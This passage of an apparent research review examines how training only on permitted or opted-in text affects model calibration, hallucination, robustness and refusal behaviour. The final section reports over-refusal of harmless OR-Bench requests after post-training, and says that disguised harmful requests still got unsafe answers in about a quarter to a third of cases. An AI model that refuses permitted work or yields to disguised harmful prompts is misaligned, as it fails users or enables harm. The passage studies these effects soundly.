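The closest thing to a direct test of permission and calibration comes from medicine. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, fine-tuned (further trained) a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family for one task. The model reads a report of a randomized trial and decides whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference, compared with a placebo or another comparator.

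All 2,657 training articles were free to read, but only 1,431 had an open licence or were in the public domain. The rest restricted commercial use or adaptation, set other conditions, or had no stated licence. Li trained one model on those 1,431 articles and another with the same configuration on the whole set, then tested both on 1,218 questions about 333 other articles. Li registered the comparison on the Open Science Framework, an online research registry, after testing the full-data model but before testing the other.

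| Measure | All 2,657 articles | 1,431 open articles | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.09% | 92.86% | −1.23 points (−2.07 to −0.34) |
| Log loss | 0.1994 | 0.2164 | +0.0170 (0.0058 to 0.0284) |
| Brier score | 0.1001 | 0.1107 | +0.0106 (0.0037 to 0.0174) |
| ECE | 0.0119 | 0.0126 | +0.0007 (−0.0105 to 0.0102) |

Filtering led to 15 more wrong answers and raised log loss and the Brier score, but Li detected no difference in ECE. This looks like a much smaller version of the change from model A to model B. However, the interval for ECE is wide compared with the scores, and its upper end would mean nearly twice the calibration error. Li's simulations for a closely related model showed that, on a test of this size, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE above 0.0184 about one time in twenty. Both models score below that level, so the test could hardly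 detect a difference in calibration between them.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, either. Li included a baseline that ignores the question and always assigns each of the three answers a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. It was right 42% of the time, and its ECE was 0.031, about the same as that of Google's Gemma 4 31B, which was right 88% of the time.

After training, Li also corrected both models' probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. A number above one makes the model less confident. For the version Li released, which was also trained only on open articles, the best number was 1.34, and the correction cut ECE from 0.037 to 0.017. If filtering made the uncorrected model more overconfident, this step could have hidden it. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020) reports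 that image models trained on subsets of a standard image collection were overconfident, and that recalibration removed the overconfidence. A developer who has suitable test questions can apply the same simple correction, so hidden overconfidence of this kind matters less in practice than the lost accuracy.

The experiment covers only part of what a consent rule would do. Li filtered the fine-tuning articles but not Qwen's pretraining text, which Alibaba has not published and may include the excluded articles. Li also did not train a model on 1,431 randomly chosen articles, the control from the earlier thought experiment. The loss of accuracy may therefore come entirely from training on fewer articles, regardless of their licences.

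Li also tested whether the models reverse their answers when the treatment and the comparator in a question are swapped, which should turn "increased" into "decreased" and vice versa. The full-data model switched 72% of these answers, and the released model switched 67%. The released model also took longer inputs, so its lower score can't be attributed to filtering. Both models kept the old direction in more than a quarter of cases. Their low ECE was measured on questions in the usual order, so a reviewer who words the comparison the other way round can't count on it.

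### Fewer examples and repeated examples

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used random subsets, which Li lacked, though for a different task. They fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter model that picks from a fixed list of options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. Language models wrote and labelled all the examples.

The model was right 86.9% of the time with all 2,818 examples and 74.3% of the time with a random 143. Expected calibration error barely differed, at 7.0 points for the full set and 6.7 for the smallest subset. For subsets of intermediate size, it ranged from 4.1 to 9.6 with no steady trend.

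The result changed when Khan and Misri repeated the examples more. A small set gives a model fewer training updates if the number of epochs is fixed, so they retrained the 143-example model for 54 epochs instead of four. Accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, but ECE rose from 6.7 to 20.6. With 564 examples and 20 epochs, ECE rose from 5.3 to 13.1. Each figure comes from one run, and 54 passes is far more than the longer-trained Comma model made over its most heavily used sources, which was 16. But the increases are large, and developers resort to repeating text when they run out of permitted data.

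Repeating training data may affect calibration more than the amount of data does. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that neural networks are typically well calibrated on their training data, and that their calibration worsens on new data by no more than their error rate does. A model that sees the same examples many times can fit them closely without doing as well on new ones, so it can become overconfident. This is unlikely if the model sees each text only once. By that reasoning, complying with opt-outs should do little harm to calibration if the developer still has enough text to avoid repetition, but training many times on a small openly licensed corpus carries more risk.

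Pretraining experiments only partly support the idea that less data makes a model's confidence less reliable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes image models pretrained on subsets of different sizes for the same number of steps, so the smaller subsets were repeated more. Subset size had little consistent effect on calibration error. However, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same images before measuring calibration, which may have reduced differences from pretraining.

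*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) tested copies of the Pythia language models saved throughout pretraining. When the models predicted ordinary text, ECE settled at a low level early on while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be well calibrated long before it has learned all it could from its corpus. This did not hold for generating facts, where copies saved before the end of the first epoch did extremely badly.

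In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked each model every question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the rest. The researchers propose that pretraining tends to correct miscalibration because doing so is an easy way to reduce prediction error. For example, if a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce its error.

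This mechanism can work with a small corpus, but only if the questions resemble the training text. That condition could fail if a consent rule removes most writing on a subject. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that all five models it tested were worse calibrated on text from unfamiliar domains. It also found lower calibration error in models pretrained on larger corpora, though those models differed in other ways. Outside language modeling, *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that larger training sets consistently lowered both error and ECE. So less data can hurt calibration in some settings, but the language-model results don't point to a general rule.

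### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that even a perfectly calibrated base model, one that matches the statistics of its training text, must invent some facts, and that it does so more often when more facts appear only once in that text. The result applies to arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate last Tuesday. It doesn't apply to arithmetic and other facts that follow from rules.

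The argument starts with an estimation method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. In a random sample, the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. The equivalent share for facts, called the monofact rate, is the proportion of fact mentions in a corpus that are the only mention of that fact. If the rate is 10%, about 10% of the fact mentions in fresh text from the same source will be new to a model trained on the corpus. To imitate the source faithfully, the model must therefore make statements it has never seen about 10% of the time. It cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false than true, so nearly all of that 10% will be false.

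With *n* training documents, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

invented facts ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The left side is the share of the model's statements that are false. The last two terms are tiny when the corpus is large and there are many possible falsehoods. "Miscalibration" here measures whether the statements a model generates with a given probability appear equally often, on average, in real text. This differs from ECE on an exam, so a model could have an exam ECE near zero and still be miscalibrated in this sense.

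The proof assumes that training documents are all true, contain at most one fact each and are independent draws from a source that never changes. It also assumes that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts and that, after training, no unseen statement stands out as more likely than the others. The bound depends heavily on this last assumption. *Innovation* (2026) points out that if unseen facts can differ in how often people mention them, a correction term grows with the corpus until the bound no longer constrains anything. Real corpora contain errors and duplicates, but Kalai and Vempala chose ideal conditions to show that models would invent facts even without bad data.

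Different kinds of facts have different monofact rates. Article titles usually appear in several places, so the theorem does not explain why models still invent them. Details in meeting notes may appear only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum.

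### What halving a corpus does to rare facts

In a corpus with 10,000 mentions of facts, 1,000 might be of facts mentioned once, 3,000 of facts mentioned twice and 6,000 of facts mentioned 20 times or more. The monofact rate would then be 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%.

If half of the mentions are now removed at random, about 500 of the facts mentioned once survive. Of the 1,500 facts mentioned twice, a quarter keep both mentions, a quarter lose both, and half, or 750, keep just one. The common facts almost never fall to a single mention. That makes 1,250 facts mentioned once, so the monofact rate is now 1,250 out of 5,000, or 25%.

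If we ignore the small terms, the minimum rate of invention for a calibrated model rises from 10% to 25%. (With only 10,000 documents, 7/√*n* would be 0.07, too large to ignore, but multiplying every count by a million makes it negligible.) The model is still calibrated, but it has learned fewer facts, so it must assign more of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. A random cut of 8%, the size of the opt-out filter in early 2025, would raise the rate in the same example only to about 12.4%.

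However, owners remove whole sites. If a fact's two mentions are on unrelated sites, the effect is much like that of the random cut, but if they are on the same site, they stay or go together. The comparison of these two cases below assumes that the common facts are spread evenly over many sites.

| | Full corpus | Random half of mentions | Half of the sites, with paired mentions together |
|---|---|---|---|
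| Mentions left | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Facts mentioned exactly once | 1,000 | 1,250 | 500 |
| Monofact rate | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Facts lost completely | 0 | 875 | 1,250 |
| Removed mentions whose fact is now missing | – | 25% | 40% |

After the random cut, the monofact rate correctly predicts what share of the removed mentions are about facts that do not appear in the model's training data. After whole sites are removed, the rate stays at 10%, but the actual share is 40%. The estimate fails because the remaining text is no longer a random sample of the original.

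A developer could therefore find that the monofact rate is unchanged after applying a consent rule and wrongly conclude that the model will make up facts no more often than before. The theorem applies to text like the remaining training data, but users will still ask about topics the removed sites covered. Kalai and colleagues list questions unlike the training data as a separate cause of error. The risk is greater if the sites that refuse consent contain many rare facts, as Google's test of obscure knowledge suggested. Copies of their content on other sites reduce the risk.

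### Experiments on rare facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by changing how often facts appear while keeping the number of training examples the same. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 statements about films, each naming an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%.

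The slope is only about half as steep as the monofact rate alone would suggest. The bound allows this because it subtracts miscalibration, and in these models miscalibration, at least in the theorem's sense, rose with the monofact rate. This complicates the simple picture in the worked example.

They then fine-tuned models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer single mentions again made fewer false statements, and they learned faster. The models are old and small and the texts are very regular, so the figures won't carry over to a web corpus, though the direction of the effect is more likely to.

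Miao and Kearns also found that deliberately miscalibrating a model could reduce false statements. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. In the smallest T5 model, false statements fell by about 40% and miscalibration rose, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The model had become overconfident about the repeated facts, so it less often produced statements it had low confidence in. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, but early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

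Comma's developers also repeated some sources more than others, though for a different reason. Nobody knows whether the repetition made Comma make up less information, made it overconfident, or both.

### What post-training does to confidence

The theorem applies to base models, but most people use models that have been through post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would never invent anything if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The bound would not rule this out, because such a model would imitate its training text poorly and so be miscalibrated. Post-training could move a model in that direction, which would offset some of the effect of the rare facts missing from a restricted corpus.

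Common tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalizing mistakes accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

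Post-training usually makes models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Instruction tuning raised ECE in all six, by 0.13 on average, even as it improved accuracy. Using the usual chat format added another 0.03. In that format, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 73.0% and its ECE from 0.04 to 0.24.

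Part of the problem is that models report more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for the model's supposed own answer, depending on how they asked. Calibration improved, without retraining, when the answer was presented as the user's.

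The type of post-training also affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version trained to imitate example answers was still fairly well calibrated, but the one further trained on people's preferences between answers was much worse. They argue that imitation, like pretraining, rewards accurate probabilities, and that preference training does not. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found this damage to calibration in every language tested, including some unlikely to appear in the tuning data. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes it to developers generally not measuring calibration, and so not training for it.

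Instruction tuning raised ECE by 0.13 on average, more than ten times the largest increase in Li's interval for removing nearly half of the training articles. The two figures come from different tasks and slightly different versions of ECE, and Li's models were recalibrated. Even so, the gap is large enough that a developer worried about overconfidence should look at post-training before blaming a consent rule.

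## Robustness to unusual cases, missing groups and false claims

A model can do well on ordinary questions and still fail on unusual ones. Researchers use "robustness" for several abilities, and each depends on a different aspect of the training data.

| Kind of robustness | Example of a failure | What the corpus would have to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with a new kind of input | A model recognises dogs in photographs but not in sketches | Variety, such as whole styles, formats or subjects |
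| Serving rare groups as well as common ones | A model understands standard English better than a minority dialect | Examples from the group, or enough of them compared with everything else |
| Resisting misleading input | A model accepts a false claim that resembles a true one | Accurate accounts of the matter, or practice with misleading questions |

The amount of data removed therefore poorly predicts the effect on robustness. A corpus can lose half its text and keep nearly all its variety, but removing just a few websites can eliminate most of its text in one dialect.

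### Examples that appear only once

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why rare examples matter out of proportion to their number. Most large collections of data have a long tail, in which a few kinds of case are common and a great many appear only once or twice. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, seen from different angles and in different settings. If a model has seen some kind of case only once and can't work out the right answer from its other examples, it has to memorize that one to get similar cases right later. Because it can't tell which of these cases will come up again, it has to memorize the ones that won't as well.

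Suppose a collection has 1,000 bird photographs, with 90 of each of ten common species and one of each of 100 rare species. New photographs arrive in the same proportions, and one example is enough to recognise a species, so a model that stores every example can name all the new birds. If a developer removes half the photographs at random, about 50 rare species disappear and accuracy falls to about 95%. But if all the rare birds were on one website whose owner refuses permission, the collection loses only 10% of its photographs and accuracy falls to 90%. Repeating the remaining photographs in training would not help the model recognise the missing species.

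Feldman calculates error rates for a more realistic long tail, with 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible model gets about 15% of new cases wrong. A model that fails to store these one-off examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

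Feldman cites evidence from real models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can depend on any one example. Accuracy on a test of photographed house numbers was 82.7% with differential privacy and 92.8% without it. The method may also reduce accuracy in other ways, so lost memorization may not explain the whole gap.

Feldman's argument is about classification, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how well such results apply to typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of familiar features. If so, losing them would harm the model more than Feldman's calculation suggests.

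### Experiments that discard data on purpose

Much of the evidence on losing training examples comes from data pruning, in which developers score examples and keep a subset, usually to save computation. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) trained a model briefly, scored each example by how easily that model classified it, and trained a new model on a subset chosen by those scores.

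In one mathematical analysis, the best choice of which training examples to keep depends on *P*/*N*, the number of examples divided by the number of model parameters. When the ratio is high, it is best to keep the hard, unusual examples, because the easy ones add little. When it is low, it is best to keep the easy, typical ones, because a model can't learn from outliers until it has learned the basics. The same switch appeared in an image classifier trained on parts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) later proved that keeping easy examples is optimal when data is scarce, and that a slightly modified form of keeping hard ones is optimal when data is plentiful.

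If the same holds for text, opt-outs and open licensing could harm models in different ways. A developer who honours opt-outs still has trillions of tokens, so losing unusual material would matter more than losing ordinary material. For a developer who uses only openly licensed text, the lack of ordinary material may matter more, which would fit Comma's weakness on questions about everyday situations.

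Sorscher and colleagues also tested pruning on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The best methods could discard about 20% of the photographs without lowering accuracy. But every method they tried worsened the imbalance between classes, and this hurt performance until they enforced some balance.

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) measured each model's accuracy on its worst class as well as its average accuracy. One pruning method had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but did very badly on its worst classes. When it kept a tenth of the data, it removed some classes entirely.

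Removing data can make a model more robust if the developer removes the right data. One method sets each class's quota in proportion to a preliminary model's error rate on that class, then chooses examples at random within the class. A model trained on half of CIFAR-100, selected this way, reached 45.4% accuracy on its worst class, compared with 35.8% for a model trained on all the data. Average accuracy fell by less than 6%.

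A simple case from the same paper shows why there is a trade-off. Two classes are equally common, but the examples in one vary twice as much as those in the other. The dividing line with the fewest errors overall misclassifies 4.8% of the less varied class and 12.1% of the more varied one. Training on one example of the less varied class for every two of the more varied class moves the line, and both error rates become 9.1%. The average error rises slightly, from about 8.5% to 9.1%, but the error rate for the more varied class falls by three points.

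Later methods have reduced the damage without removing it. *RCAP* (2026) compares eight pruning methods on CIFAR-10 by accuracy on the worst-served group, which was 91.1% with all the data. The methods scored between 88.9% and 90.6% with half the data, and between 83.5% and 89.7% with 30%. The best result came from *RCAP*'s own method, which changes its selection during training. A developer can't do this with text whose owner has refused permission, because that text must stay out throughout training. For methods that rank examples by a score, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that keeping 30% or less of the data is generally a mistake.

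### Pruning text for language models

Language-model experiments mostly measure average performance. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) pruned a filtered 7.6-billion-token sample of Common Crawl. They ranked passages by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and trained small models (124 million parameters) on different parts of the ranking. Keeping the middle 50% improved the trained models' perplexity on held-out web text by about 1% over using everything. Keeping the middle 30% did almost as well. Random subsets did worse than the chosen ones at every size.

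*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that this advantage disappears with larger models and longer training. The researchers took a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest prediction error. They estimate that the same could happen for a 240-trillion-token crawl with around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training. By their method of counting, that is more than 20 million times what the first Comma model needed.

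Their result suggests that a developer with plenty of computing power and little permitted text should be wary of discarding more of it for quality. Quality filters remove far more text than opt-outs do. The version modelled on RefinedWeb, for example, kept only 13% of the tokens. These filters also discard some rare knowledge. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) builds a test of obscure facts from documents that a standard filter rejects. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) warns that small high-quality collections lack the diversity needed for pretraining. Loosening the filters on permitted text might recover some of the variety lost to consent rules, though neither Marion's team nor Mohri's tested this.

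### Variety and size in image models

The clearest experiments on data variety use CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. Its accuracy drops unusually little on new kinds of pictures. A typical model trained on ImageNet loses about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set built in nearly the same way, while CLIP loses about 6.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated why. Since better models usually do better on every test, they used a measure called effective robustness:

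effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the model's score on the standard test

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on a shifted test minus the accuracy expected from its score on the standard test. The expected accuracy is based on models trained on ImageNet. If ImageNet models that score 75% on the standard test usually score 63% on the shifted one, a model that scores 75% on the standard test and 69% on the shifted one has an effective robustness of 6 points.

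Earlier studies had found that randomly removing training images lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also ruled out the captions as a direct cause. They trained models on the same 463,622 ImageNet pictures, once with the original captions and once with plain class labels, and the captions made no difference to robustness. Models became more robust when trained on a more varied set of images, YFCC-15M, which has about 15 million captioned photographs from a Creative Commons collection on Flickr. So at least one openly licensed collection made models more robust than a carefully labelled standard one did.

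However, no single source is best for everything. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six collections. Pictures from Shutterstock, a commercial image library, worked best for recognising sketches, while pictures from Reddit gave the most robustness to objects in odd positions and settings. Models trained on YFCC did much worse on artistic renditions than models trained on LAION, a collection drawn from the general web. Models trained on a mixture of the two fell in between, even when the mixture had twice as many images. Losing a source can therefore help or hurt, depending on the test and on what remains.

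In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of styles while keeping the amount of data similar, then tested the models on sketches.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| All styles, with sketches of some objects that were wrong answers in the test | 28.1% |
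| All styles, with sketches only of objects outside the test | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on other styles made up for much of the loss from having no sketches, but not all of it. Surprisingly, the third row shows that adding some sketches made the model slightly worse. The researchers suggest that it learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the objects it had seen sketched before. Something similar could happen when only some owners of a kind of material give permission. If a corpus has medical articles about only a few diseases, a model might be biased towards those diseases whenever it processes medical language. None of these studies tested this on text.

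A missing style may also be easy to add later. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an image model trained almost entirely on photographs, which then learns artistic styles from a few examples that artists could choose to supply. Some art remained in the training set after filtering, which reduced the number of images containing artwork from 315 to 72 in samples of 10,000.

### Choosing by owner

Pruning is an imperfect proxy for consent rules. Someone who prunes a dataset can see all of it, choose examples for their usefulness and put some back if a group suffers. Consent rules select examples by owner rather than difficulty, so there is no particular reason to expect them to target hard classes, as some pruning methods do, and the gaps measured on CIFAR-100 do not estimate the effect of opt-outs. Developers also have less control over the damage under a consent rule. They can still improve the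 balance by using less of the common material, as Vysogorets and colleagues did, but only if some examples of the rare group remain.

Requiring consent harms a group most when permission is linked to who wrote the text or whom it describes. Levendowski argues in *How Copyright Law Creates Biased Artificial Intelligence* that copyright creates such a link by encouraging developers to use data that is easy to obtain and legally safe, even when it is demonstrably biased. One of her examples, reported in Authors Alliance's *Amanda Levendowski on Fair Use for Fairer AI* (2018), is the email archive of Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed during a fraud investigation. Developers have trained AI on these emails, and researchers have used them to study gender bias and power dynamics.

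*How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018) also argues that copyright favours established companies. Facebook can train on messages and photos from its own service, and rich companies can buy data, while newcomers have to use what is free. The paper proposes fair use as the remedy, since it would let developers train on a wider range of works.

Fast Forward Labs' *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), a reply to a draft of her article, accepts the legal reasoning but argues that the benefits are overstated. It says there is no reason to expect recent textbooks to be less biased than Wikipedia. This is a fair objection to the remedy, but it doesn't address the narrower worry that some people are barely present in permitted text.

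Old books are the clearest example of how permitted data can leave groups out. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large collection of permitted text whose public-domain section includes about 2 million books from the Internet Archive. Many works in that section date from the 18th and 19th centuries or earlier. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that the language people use about racial and other minorities has changed substantially even in the last few decades. A model that relied on such books would be trained on plenty of text about some groups but very little by them, and on few modern words. Developers can avoid much of this by adding recent openly licensed material, as Comma's developers did. Van Oort and colleagues hope that choosing mostly curated sources will make their Dutch corpus less biased than web text.

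CommonCanvas is a family of image generators trained on a small licensed collection. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes how its developers gathered about 70 million Creative Commons images, many without usable captions, and generated new captions automatically. The training set was less than 3% the size of LAION, but people judged the largest model's pictures comparable to those of Stable Diffusion 2, a well-known image generator. These ratings measure general quality, so they don't show whether the model draws people from different countries equally well or how it handles unusual requests.

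Using only licensed data doesn't necessarily remove the subjects that matter to owners who refuse to license their work. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows CommonCanvas producing recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The paper describes the training set as free of copyrighted pictures of such characters, but also prints images of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse from that set. This is mildly reassuring for robustness, because a model can learn about a subject from other people's pictures of it.

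### The unrestricted web leaves people out too

These gaps matter only relative to those in the data a developer would otherwise use. A small, active minority of users writes most of the web, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these users come disproportionately from rich, educated Western populations.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured one such gap by searching twelve mostly English training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. An automatic classifier found it in 0.18% of documents in the least filtered corpus and 0.007% in another. These figures are probably too high, because when native speakers checked documents the classifier had flagged in C4, they found features of the variety in fewer than half.

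Filtering widened the gap. C4's banned-word list reduced the variety's share from 0.11% to 0.07%, and most of the 16 filters the researchers tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English. In FineWeb-Edu, the educational corpus that Fan and colleagues filtered by opt-outs, the share was 0.0009%, or about nine documents in a million. Both versions of that corpus contained so little of the variety that comparing them was unlikely to reveal a loss for its speakers.

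Other filters also affect groups unequally. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) divides people named in web documents by gender and by whether they come from Western or post-colonial countries. One quality filter removed 33% to 45% of the mentions, depending on the group, and another removed 11% to 17%. *FineVision* (2025) cites an earlier finding that keeping only English captions made image models perform worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups but raised their scores on Western-centred tests.

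So replacing filtered web text with permitted text doesn't necessarily make a model serve minorities worse. The effect depends on which sources remain and how the developer filters them. The largest risk is probably losing platforms that host users' conversations, because they hold much informal writing and one company's refusal can remove the words of millions of people. Fan and colleagues compared topics and formats before and after opt-outs, which wouldn't show whether a dialect had disappeared.

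### False claims and misleading questions

For misleading input, the main concern is that accurate sources opt out of the training data while inaccurate ones remain. News outlets' refusals follow this pattern, and Fan and colleagues' filtered model did worse on falsified claims.

Mohri and colleagues added random strings of letters to the training data and, in separate experiments, real documents with the words shuffled. Small models performed worse, but larger ones trained for long enough nearly overcame the effect of the random strings and often improved with the shuffled documents, apparently because they could still learn which words belong together. The researchers note, however, that false content that looks just like good text could do real harm. They didn't find large amounts of it in Common Crawl, but they studied the crawl before owners' refusals changed its contents. A consent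 rule could increase the share of such text by removing accurate documents.

Two sources can also disagree without either being obviously false. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tests whether models can recall every verified account of an obscure event when the accounts conflict. If one of two accounts appears only on sites that refuse permission, a model trained without those sites would learn only the other, and nothing in its training data would contradict it.

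Some failures have little to do with missing text. For example, Li's full-data model gave wrong answers when a question swapped the treatment and the comparator. Li considered a version also trained on swapped questions but rejected it because of its log loss, without checking whether its answers were more consistent.

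## Refusal and harmful output when troubling text is missing

A model that gives no useful help with a harmful request may be refusing, or it may lack the knowledge to help. For example, a user might ask three models how to grow a dangerous virus. The first has learned the method, recognizes the danger and declines. The second misses the danger and tries to help, but its advice is useless because it never learned the method. The third has learned the method and normally declines such requests, but it answers in full because the user calls the virus by a local name that the model doesn't connect with danger. The second model would fail a test that counts refusals but pass one that counts usable harmful answers.

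Refusing a harmful request, knowing a dangerous method and recognising harm depend on different training text, so a restricted corpus could affect each one differently. Developers can teach refusal after pretraining with a fairly small set of examples. Knowledge of a dangerous method comes mostly from pretraining, and so does much of the ability to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form. In nearly all the experiments on this subject, researchers remove text because it is toxic or dangerous, so the results are only indirect evidence about consent rules.

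### Where refusals come from

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested several families of models at successive stages of training. The first Apertus 8B, whose pretraining corpus left out opted-out pages, can usefully be compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose corpus Meta has not published. The researchers tested each one as a base model and again after its developers' own post-training. They also trained both base models on safety examples of their own, which paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.

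| Model and stage | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts (%) | Toxicity of output (lower is safer) | Refusals on OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, base | 12.2 | 45.9 | 2.1 |
| Apertus 8B, developers' post-training | 0.7 | 4.7 | 82.6 |
| Apertus 8B, base plus the new safety examples | 0.9 | 3.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 19.8 | 48.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, developers' post-training | 0.8 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
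| Llama 3.1 8B, base plus the new safety examples | 0.9 | 2.0 | 23.0 |

Neither base model refused much, and both produced a lot of toxic text. Their developers' post-training removed most of the unsafe answers and toxicity. The new safety examples did about as well, with almost equal results on both models. So leaving out opted-out pages does not seem to make it hard to teach a model to refuse. That conclusion applies only to a mild restriction, since Apertus still had 15 trillion tokens of training data. Nobody has published the same test for a model trained only on openly licensed text.

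Post-training also makes models refuse harmless requests. OR-Bench consists of requests that resemble harmful ones but are meant to be safe. Neuwinger and colleagues had a judge model check them, and it rated around 20% as harmful, so the ideal refusal rate is closer to 20% than to zero. By that standard, Llama answered most of the requests it should have declined, while Apertus must have refused more than three-quarters of the harmless ones. On XSTest, Apertus refused only 8% of the 250 safe prompts.

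In the updated Apertus 1.5 8B, refusals on OR-Bench rose from 3.6% to 83.2% during the last stage of post-training. The pretraining text didn't change during that stage, so it can't have caused the rise. As with overconfidence, a developer whose model refuses too much should check post-training first.

Some base models refuse requests. The Apertus 1.5 base model gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the harmful prompts, but it also refused about 38% of harmless English requests written to resemble harmful ones. The Qwen3.5 base model refused 28% of the OR-Bench requests. These refusals probably occur because developers now include instructions and chat-style answers in the later part of pretraining. Base models are hard to test because they often continue a prompt instead of answering it. On several of the other tests, the judge could score fewer than half of the replies from the first Apertus base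 model.

When the researchers disguised harmful requests with known tricks, the finished Apertus 8B still gave unsafe answers to 31.8% of them and the finished Llama 3.1 8B to 24.6%. Further safety training, followed by preference training, reduced these rates to 0.2% and 0.5%. The rates depend on one fairly strict judge model. Two other judges agreed with it only moderately about which answers were unsafe, but their ratings also showed that the extra training helped.

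### Recognising harm takes some exposure to it

Refusal examples teach a model how to respond once it has recognised a harmful request. They can't cover every language, nickname and local reference that people might use in such a request, so the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining to recognise the rest.

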